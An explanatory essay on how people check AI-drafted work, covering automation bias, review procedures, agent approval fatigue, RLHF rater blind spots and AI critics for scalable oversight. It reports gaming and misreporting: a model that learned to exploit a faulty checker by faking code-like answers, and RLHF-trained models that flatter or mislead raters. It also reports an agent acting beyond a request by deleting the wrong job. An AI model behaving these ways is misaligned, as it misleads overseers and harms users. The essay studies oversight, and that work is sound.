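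The number of changes that one person submits may matter more than whether an AI wrote them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects for AI research and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate was below 30%.

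The evidence on security is also mixed. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with AI assistants wrote code with more vulnerabilities and were more confident that it was secure. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) describes a study of student programmers in which AI help had only a small effect on security. Both studies used AI systems that are now several generations old.

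### When the draft helps

Machine drafts produced the clearest net gain in translation and did the clearest harm in parser labeling, but in both cases the final work moved closer to the machine's version. The results differ partly because people use the work for different purposes. Readers lose nothing if a good translation resembles Google's, but a parser's test is unfair if the labels used to score it resemble that parser's output, even when each label is defensible. For the same reason, labels made with GPT-4's suggestions were no longer a fair test of GPT-4, whether or not they described the conversations less accurately.

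Errors are also easier to locate in some kinds of work. A translator can find a missing clause by comparing each sentence of the draft with the matching sentence of the original. A code reviewer has no similar list of places where a fault might be. ChatGPT's review pointed out some of those places, but developers reported no more of the planted faults with it than without it.

Programmers who wrote code with a chatbot saved about 30 minutes for each extra fault they missed. That is a good trade for a hobby project but a bad one for software that controls a medical device, unless the programmer spends some of the saved time on testing.

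Post-editing reduced errors at Autodesk and increased them at Tilde, though people were doing much the same job at both. The quality of the drafts might explain the difference, which the purpose of the work and the ease of checking do not. For a translator who catches a given share of errors, post-editing reduces errors only if the drafts are better than the break-even point.

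## Which changes to the checking procedure help?

A hospital that buys a reporting system can seldom improve the drafts it produces, but it can decide when the radiologist sees a draft and what appears beside it. Most proposals are meant to keep the reviewer's judgement independent of the draft. This protects against the draft's errors but also removes much of its benefit, because a reviewer who is less influenced by the draft is also less likely to be corrected by it. A fair test therefore has to measure a procedure's effect when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong, and the time the procedure takes.

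### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those it put at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's results, and could then revise their diagnoses.

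Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, and those who made their own judgment first reported 65%. The table shows accuracy on findings that radiologists rarely disagree about, where the correct answer is most certain.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, judging first reduces errors only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings, so judging first would have left slightly more errors. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (91% and 90%).

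The radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that differed from the AI's, so their results were close to what they would have been without it. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did.

The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged ones when they saw the AI's output from the start and 65% when they judged first. They may already have been looking carefully for these findings, in which case judging first helps least with the most serious mistakes.

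Judging first took about the same time, averaging 191 seconds per case compared with 189. But the AI didn't reduce the writing for either group, because everyone had to answer the same questions about each image. A radiologist who wrote a full report before opening the draft would lose the time the draft was meant to save. Noting only the main findings first would keep most of the saving in typing, but the experiment did not test this.

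In a later trial, doctors made more use of the AI after judging first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases to diagnose. One group could read an analysis by GPT-4 before answering. The other group answered using ordinary reference works, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Doctors scored 75% with reference works alone and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis, while those who saw it first scored 85%.

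The 3-point difference between doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and those who judged first could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better (P = 0.026). Among those who judged first, scores on these questions rose in 36% of cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 8%.

The trial did not separate cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, so it cannot show whether judging first protected doctors from the AI's errors. The AI probably made few errors, since on its own it scored at least as well as either group. Judging first took 9% longer on average, or 15% longer after excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

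### Comparing two independent versions

A reviewer who works independently still has to decide what to do when the AI disagrees. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each get 10% of cases wrong, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong in 1% of cases, and exactly one will be wrong in 18%. If the radiologist settles a share r of the disagreements correctly, then:

final error rate = 1% + 18% × (1 − r)

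A radiologist who always keeps their own answer settles half the disagreements correctly, which gives an error rate of 10%, the same as working alone. In the earlier example, a reviewer who edited drafts and caught a third of their errors had a final error rate of 6.7%. To beat 6.7%, the radiologist has to settle at least 69% of disagreements correctly. In practice the percentage has to be higher, because a case that is hard for the radiologist is often hard for the AI too, so both will be wrong more than 1% of the time.

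Everett and colleagues designed their system to help with this step. It produced a table that listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. This may be why their doctors revised more answers than the veterinary radiologists did, although the tasks were also very different.

The AI's version has to be independent too. Doctors who made their own judgment first then pasted the case and their answers into the system together. The AI had instructions to analyse the case separately, but in 14 of 29 sampled cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI went first, this happened in 1 of 29. A doctor could easily mistake such copying for a second opinion. Hospitals can prevent it by running the AI before the doctor enters any diagnoses.

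The rule for settling disagreements also matters. In breast screening, hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader raised the share of cancers caught in the Netherlands but not in England, where disagreements went to arbitration.

### Forcing a pause

A less drastic change is to delay the AI's answer or make the reviewer do something before accepting it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make a decision before seeing it and then revise.

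These three delays had similar effects, so the table combines them. It shows how often people chose the right ingredient to replace. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With the delays, people regained nearly half of the accuracy they had lost when the AI was wrong, and lost about a sixth of the accuracy they had gained when it was right. That is a better trade-off than the veterinary radiologists got from judging first. But the AI in the delay study was wrong far more often than theirs, and overall accuracy hardly changed. People who saw a wrong suggestion after a delay still did much worse than people with no AI.

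Participants found the delayed versions more complex, but were about as willing to use them often. Those who liked or trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose a design by asking users what they preferred could pick one that leads them to catch fewer errors. A 30-second wait per X-ray would also add 50 minutes to a list of 100.

There is less evidence that asking checkers questions before they approve a draft helps. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. Before deciding whether to accept the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a step changed, some did both, and a control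 group was asked no questions.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think such questions are better than none. Participants thought the "what if" questions were the more helpful kind.

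### Telling reviewers about the AI

Telling reviewers where a draft came from takes almost no time, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers of mammograms corrected more errors when they were told the source, but people labelling quotes accepted GPT-4's suggestions about as often whether or not they were told. One possible reason is that the mammogram readers had also read a summary of the AI's typical failures, while the quote labellers had only a general notice.

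Reviewers can use an overall error rate to decide how carefully to check, but not where to look. If a system omits 10% of pneumothoraces and 1% of rib fractures, a radiologist with 20 seconds to spare should check the edges of the lungs. A radiologist who saw only an overall accuracy of 97% wouldn't know about this difference, and might check less as a result.

Pesapane suggests that doctors add one line to a list whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, the list would show where the AI tends to fail in their department. Keeping the list would take little effort but, like hospitals' records of disagreements with trainees, it would leave out any error that nobody noticed.

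Giving checkers contextual information about a case may help more than giving them a warning. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, this information made radiologists more accurate, while the AI's predictions did not help them on average.

Pesapane also wants radiologists to learn to notice when they are reading faster, because automation bias, unlike tiredness, gives no warning. Training would plausibly help, but researchers have seldom tested it properly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that compared doctors given wrong AI advice with doctors given error-free AI advice. All the doctors had AI training, so the trial can measure the harm from wrong advice but not whether training reduced it. A better test would assign the training at random and then give everyone the same faulty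 drafts.

Experience is not a substitute for such training. In the imaging studies, it protected radiologists from false alarms more reliably than from missed findings.

### Linking statements to their evidence

A reviewer can check a statement faster if the software shows where it came from. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes a system that links phrases in an AI summary of a medical record to the matching passages in the record. If a summary lists an allergy to penicillin, the reader can click on that phrase to see the original entry.

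*Attributable by Construction* (2026) presents a method that always links each sentence of a summary to a real passage, but lists ways the sentence can still be wrong. The AI may have misread the passage, attached the wrong person or date to it, or merged two claims that differ slightly. The reviewer still has to read the passage, but may skip it because the link looks reassuring.

Highlighting the evidence can have the same drawback. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers that used colour to link the reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights sped them up to about 47 seconds per answer. They recognised 84% of the right answers as right, but only 55% of the wrong answers as wrong.

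Software can help checkers find omissions by starting from the source and listing what the AI left out. Links don't help with this, because a missing sentence has nothing to link from. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for researchers who edit AI drafts and ask a chatbot about the source papers. The interface extracts claims from the papers and shows in red those that the chatbot's answer omits.

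The list of omissions can be incomplete. In two tests, the software found 62% and 88% of the claims in a reference set. A researcher who checked only the red list would miss any claim the software had not extracted. The study tested the interface with 26 researchers at NASA, but it mainly measured their trust, confidence and reliance on the draft, not how many planted omissions they found.

### Highlighting the uncertain parts

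Software can also mark the words or claims that the AI is least sure of, so that the reviewer checks those first. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that got four of them wrong. People agreed with the AI more often when the screen marked uncertain words in red than when it showed no uncertainty. When it gave a score for each step of the reasoning, agreement did not rise, but people searched the web and opened source links less. None of the displays made their answers reliably more accurate.

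People may have treated unmarked text as safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for producing such marks, warns that readers may assume unmarked text has been checked. When a model repeats the same false claim in every answer, the method is at its weakest, because it treats consistency as a sign of confidence. A reviewer who relied on the marks would then miss the AI's most confident errors.

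Highlights can still help people find serious errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations, such as reversed meanings and wrong numbers, and had 24 professional translators edit them. Those who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those who did not. But most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

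The effect of highlights on time depended on the text. About two thirds of the translators took longer on biomedical texts with highlights than without, up to twice as long. About the same share worked faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlighted medical terms take time to look up, while style problems are quick to fix.

The study can also be used to test whether highlights draw attention away from unmarked text. In one version, the highlights marked words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. The table shows how much of the marked and unmarked text translators edited when they saw these highlights, compared with others who worked on the same text without them. The figures for unmarked text are calculated from ratios that Sarti and colleagues report.

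| | Edited by translators without highlights | Edited by translators with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch: marked text | 28% | 26% |
| Dutch: unmarked text | 11% | 6% |
| Italian: marked text | 18% | 37% |
| Italian: unmarked text | 3% | 8% |

The Dutch translators edited the highlighted text about as much as their colleagues did but the other text only about half as much, as we would expect if highlights narrowed their attention. But the Italian translators edited more of both. Only three translators per language saw these highlights, so the results may reflect their personal habits. Fewer edits could also mean fewer needless changes.

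Highlights probably do the most harm when a draft leaves something out, because software that marks doubtful words cannot mark missing ones. To test this, researchers would have to remove sentences from drafts and see whether reviewers with highlights notice the gaps less often than reviewers without them.

### Planting known errors

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, adding deliberate errors should make them more alert. Airports already do this with X-ray software that projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's belongings, then tells the screener it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain if they miss too many of these images.

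*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested whether adding extra targets helps people find rare ones. In the study, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays that all contained a T into 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the ordinary Ts and raised no more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share they found rose from 68% to 76%.

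The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. When students looked for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. If the same is true of drafts, deleting mentions of pneumothorax from draft reports would keep radiologists alert to missing pneumothoraces but not to missing fractures. A hospital would have to plant many kinds of error, including the ones its AI makes.

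Planted errors also measure the detection rate, which ordinary sign-off records cannot do. A radiologist who met one planted error a day would meet 50 in ten working weeks. If they caught 40, their true detection rate for such errors would probably be between 67% and 89%. The test takes little time at that frequency, but before a report reaches a patient, the software has to remove any planted error the radiologist missed.

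Planted errors also have to look real. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. But 51 screeners who examined a sample of these images judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who recognise a test can score well without being good at finding real weapons. A planted error in a report would have the same problem if its wording differed from the AI's usual style.

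### A time budget

Suppose a draft saves 25% of the time a task takes, and a hospital wants some cases done blind, meaning that the radiologist writes a full report before comparing it with the draft. Let s be the share of time that a draft saves, and c the time the comparison takes as a share of the unaided task. The saving is gone when the share of cases done blind reaches:

s ÷ (s + c)

| Time for the comparison | Cases done blind when a 25% saving is gone |
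|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% of the unaided task | 71% |
| 25% of the unaided task | 50% |
| 75% of the unaided task | 25% |

The last row also covers a hospital where one person writes a report without seeing the draft while another checks the draft as usual, because a normal check takes 75% as long as unaided work.

In the CT experiment by Acosta and colleagues, drafts cut the median time per scan by 138 seconds. If radiologists read some scans before seeing the draft, then took a minute to compare their reading with it, they could do this for about 70% of scans before losing all the time the drafts saved.

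Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the radiologist settles disagreements. If they settle 80% correctly, then in the example with unrelated errors, working blind and then comparing has an error rate of 4.6%, against 6.7% for editing drafts. Doing 71% of cases blind would use up the entire 25% saving and lower the overall error rate to about 5.2%, or 1.5 fewer errors per 100 cases.

A smaller sample takes much less time. If radiologists reported 10% of cases without seeing the draft, and comparing each report with its draft took 10% as long as an unaided report, the hospital would still save 21.5% of the radiologists' time. The sample would do little for patients whose radiologists started from drafts, but it would show how often the drafts and the radiologists' unaided reports disagree.

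## What does this mean for people who approve or rate AI work?

Hospitals use drafts to save doctors time. AI companies also rely on people's judgements to train their systems and keep them under control, so errors that reviewers miss can affect what the next system does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that scalable oversight extends to AI systems that may be more capable than the people evaluating them. Much of the research aims to produce signals for training a model, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), but once a model is in use, a person often has to decide whether to accept its answer.

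### Is checking easier than producing?

Proposals for scalable oversight commonly assume that a person needs less time or skill to tell a right answer from a wrong one than to produce a right answer. For example, most people would take a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could quickly confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051.

Checking work is not always much easier than doing it. For example, checking a radiology report for omissions takes most of the work of writing one. Sinha and colleagues found that language models often fail to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems they can solve themselves (cited in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*).

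Even where the premise holds, it describes what a check would achieve if somebody carried it out. Let s be the chance that a proper check would reveal an error, and a the chance that the reviewer carries one out. Then:

detection rate = a × s

The premise is about how well people find problems on their own and how much effort checking takes. The evidence on drafts suggests that people who find problems well on their own can still miss many of them when they are shown a draft. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists found nearly all of a set of cancers when working alone, but missed a third of them when the cases came with a wrong "Normal" label.

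Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers and was hard for participants to answer alone. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They saw its answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After their research, participants answered 74% correctly, or 73% if they also had an AI-written list of points to look into. They would have done as well by copying all of GPT-4's answers. If the participants who scored 74% kept 95% of GPT-4's right answers, they must have corrected only about 11% of its wrong ones. If they kept 90%, they corrected about 26%.

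Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned a bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the AI's conclusion when they found support for any part of its argument.

Ten other people used web searches without AI and were right on 73% of the questions. If they were also right on 73% of the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, they did much better on those than the people with AI, but those questions were probably harder, so they may have done worse on them. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show that the AI's answers held good researchers back.

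An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who consulted a language model did better than the model alone or people working without it. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that people had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not.

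### Approving an agent's work

An AI agent may ask for permission before each step of a task, such as running a command on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approved 93% of these requests, and it warns of "approval fatigue". The figure was 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

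A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If 97% of commands are safe, a developer who judges every one correctly will approve 97%. To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous.

In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the real command in one approval request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

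Developers working without an agent would rarely type such a command, so nearly all the danger comes from using the agent. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files because they worked in a test environment, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

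Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People are more critical when a request gives them more to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them for approval, though they may have rejected many out of preference. Experienced users let the agent take more steps without approval but interrupt it more often when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, but it will not catch mistakes that look normal. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval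 requests turned off.

A person may also approve the finished code before it is merged into the main program. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an OpenAI team that merged about 1,500 changes in five months without writing any code by hand. People may review a change but don't have to, and AI agents do almost all the reviewing. As the agents produced more code, people's capacity to test it became the bottleneck.

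According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the amount of code each Anthropic engineer produces tripled in a year, and the company's customers complained that many changes were only skimmed. After Anthropic introduced AI reviewers, the share of its changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person must still approve each change, but these figures don't measure how carefully that person reads it.

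### More drafts with fewer errors

Developers at Trellis (2026) merged 55% more changes per month while human review comments rose by 19%, so comments per change fell by about 23%. The changes may have needed fewer comments, or reviewers may have had less time for each one.

The formula for the final error rate can be extended to count errors. With N drafts:

errors left = N × [p(1 − d) + i]

As before, p is the drafts' error rate, d is the detection rate, and i is the rate at which reviewers add errors. The table gives two invented examples in which i is zero.

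| Drafts | Drafts with an error | Detection rate | Errors left | Errors left per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 30% | 700 | 7 |

Someone who relies on a single draft is much safer in the second example, but the total number of errors is more than 17 times higher. To keep that total at 40, reviewers would have to catch 96% of the errors. At five minutes per check, the reviewing would take about 8,300 hours instead of 83.

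The fall in the detection rate from 60% to 30% is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect some fall. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and a better system may make subtler ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an automated checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker system but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

The 700 errors could still be an improvement. If people would otherwise have done all 100,000 tasks themselves and made errors in 4% of them, they would have made 4,000 errors. This is a strong argument for using accurate drafts even if reviewers become less vigilant. It does not apply if nobody would have done the work without AI, because then the drafts add errors without replacing any. The extra work may still be worth having, depending on how serious the errors are, because one deleted database could do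 more harm than hundreds of misspelled comments.

### What a second reviewer adds

The errors left after a check tend to be the hardest to notice. Suppose 100 drafts contain one error each, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. The reviewer catches 60 errors and misses 40, 35 of which are subtle.

A second reviewer with the same abilities would catch only about 15 of the 40 errors that reached them, leaving 25. If they also caught 60%, 16 would remain. The second reviewer's catch rate is lower even if the two reviewers never communicate, because the same errors are hard for both.

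Anthropic's results fit this pattern. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5%). They refused 137 of the 937 (15%) that the check blocked. If the check and the testers had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

The same wording may also mislead both people who review a draft, in which case the second reviewer would add even less. In English breast screening, second readers found only about 30% of the cancers that first readers had missed, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. Difficult images probably explain more of that result than the first reader's influence. Adding AI judges has similar limits. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that nine leading AI judges together are worth only about two independent votes.

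### Ratings as a training signal

AI companies also ask people to rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then train the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If raters approve a certain kind of error, the original model learns to make it. If developers instead train the model on outputs that people have corrected, it learns whatever errors those people left in, as it would from edited labels.

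Suppose raters miss 30% of errors. If each rater has a 30% chance of missing any given error, about 70% of a large group will object to every faulty output, so correct outputs will still score better. But if all the raters miss the same 30% of errors, nobody will object to those errors, however many raters the company hires.

In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, most of the doctors missed each of the four errors, so a majority vote would have let all four through. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if the working conditions of raters in distress bias their ratings in the same direction, averaging does not remove the bias. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they do not show how large the problem is.

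In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how different checking errors affect training. They trained small language models to do sums, using an automated checker they had deliberately made unreliable.

| Checker's error | Result |
|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in one format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
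| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

In the last case, the model learned to write text that looked like computer code and make up the result. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was reliable. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so a low initial error rate does not show that a checker is safe to train on.

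When raters miss the same errors, they accept wrong answers, which resembles the more damaging kinds of checker error. But a person would not approve every answer that contained the word "python", so the experiment does not measure how much harm more realistic blind spots would do. Random mistakes can also do harm. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, one model reached 72% accuracy instead of 76% when the checker gave the opposite verdict on 40% of questions, and another model's training collapsed when the checker did so on 30%.

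Ratings can also depend more on what people like than on whether an answer is right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors and inconsistency affected people's overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. Training on approval can therefore raise approval without raising correctness, a problem that *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines.

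OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes it as saying that the changes weakened another signal that had limited the flattery. OpenAI says trials with users had seemed positive, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. If most users enjoy flattery, collecting more of their ratings will not cancel out that preference.

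### Can evaluators do better than doctors?

A doctor checks drafts between other duties, but an AI company can choose and train its evaluators and give them time to look for errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that developers can reduce mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care, but not eliminate them. Expertise may help too, since language-technology specialists caught more errors in machine translations than professional translators did.

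Having 20 minutes per question and knowing that some answers were wrong did not stop the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers from making mistakes. They were not experts in the subjects, though, so the result does not show how well experts would do.

Training raters is harder when experts disagree about what a good answer is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts' ratings of AI answers about mental health. Only about 9% of the variation in their scores for how well the answers handled boundaries reflected differences between the answers. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Averaging their scores can produce a rating that none of them would have given.

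In one respect, evaluators of advanced AI have a harder job than the doctors in these studies. A radiologist can read an X-ray without the draft, so a hospital can ask for an independent opinion first. Scalable oversight is partly meant for work that people cannot do unaided, where they have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

Hiding the AI's answer may not make an evaluator independent. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators can be swayed by what they expect a model to say. For example, an evaluator judging whether a powerful model is honest about its goals can guess that it will claim to be trustworthy, and may already be inclined to believe it.

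Planted errors also differ from real ones. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, but a real mistake can look routine. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The user could catch that only by noticing that it was the wrong job. Real errors can also be easier to catch, because a failed test or a colleague's complaint may reveal them later.

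### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European rules for human oversight of AI address automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of this tendency. The rules will apply to some high-risk systems from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October).

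Awareness may not be enough to change behaviour, since people labelling quotes accepted GPT-4's suggestions about as readily when they knew the source as when they didn't. Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate or require anyone to measure the actual rate.

The organisation that uses an AI system controls much of what affects checking, such as how many drafts each person reviews. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility between providers and these organisations as asymmetric. A provider can warn a hospital about automation bias, but the hospital decides whether its radiologists have time to act on the warning.

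For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires that at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The article does not specify whether "separately" means that each person must decide without seeing the other's conclusion. Even if it does, both people would start from the match that the AI suggested.

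## Can AI checkers repair the human check?

If people miss many of the errors in AI work, a second AI could look for those errors and point them out. In one proposal, called critique, an AI lists the faults it finds in a draft and a person decides which of them are real. In another, called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Both assume that people can judge a claim about a fault more easily than they can find the fault.

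### A critique, step by step

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's work on computer code. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's address began with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to find faults, quoted that line and commented that the check was insecure, partly because someone could give another folder a similar name.

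The address "/safedir-private/passwords" begins with the right letters but belongs to a different folder, so the function would wrongly open it. Someone who would never have thought of this trick can now confirm the claim in a minute, then correct the code or give it a lower rating.

A critique can also turn an omission into a statement that a person can check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an AI summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so a reader can quickly confirm an omission they might not have noticed.

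### What the early critics added

Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had people list the faults in summaries of long texts, either alone or with up to eight AI critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to hide. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. People with AI help didn't seem to accept bad criticisms more often, since those who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the criticisms listed with AI help to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without it.

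Everyone in this experiment saw the summary, so the experiment measures how much critiques help a person check a draft, not whether the draft had made its errors harder to find. The instructions told people to read only as much of the text as they needed, which may have left more flaws for the AI to find. Even with critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

By 2024, AI critics could find more faults than the people they were helping. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors planted subtle faults in code, and both ChatGPT and CriticGPT found many more of them than other contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The people planting the faults were supposed to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, so the test did not favour the AI.

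Contractors who worked with the AI checker CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by removing false claims. These teams reported fewer invented faults and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors alone. When CriticGPT wrote longer lists of faults, it found more real ones but also invented more.

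OpenAI also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic objected to an answer, a second rater reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably found real faults that the first raters had missed, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to. The critique may also have swayed the second rater.

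### Dividing the work between people and AI

Once an AI is better than most people at a checking task, having a person review all its verdicts may make the result worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried giving people only the cases where the AI was unsure. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater and people recruited online both searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate.

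The AI was more accurate overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It judged 60.5% of those correctly, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people working unaided. The table shows the results when people decided those 280 sentences and the AI decided the rest.

| Who judged the sentences | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
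| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

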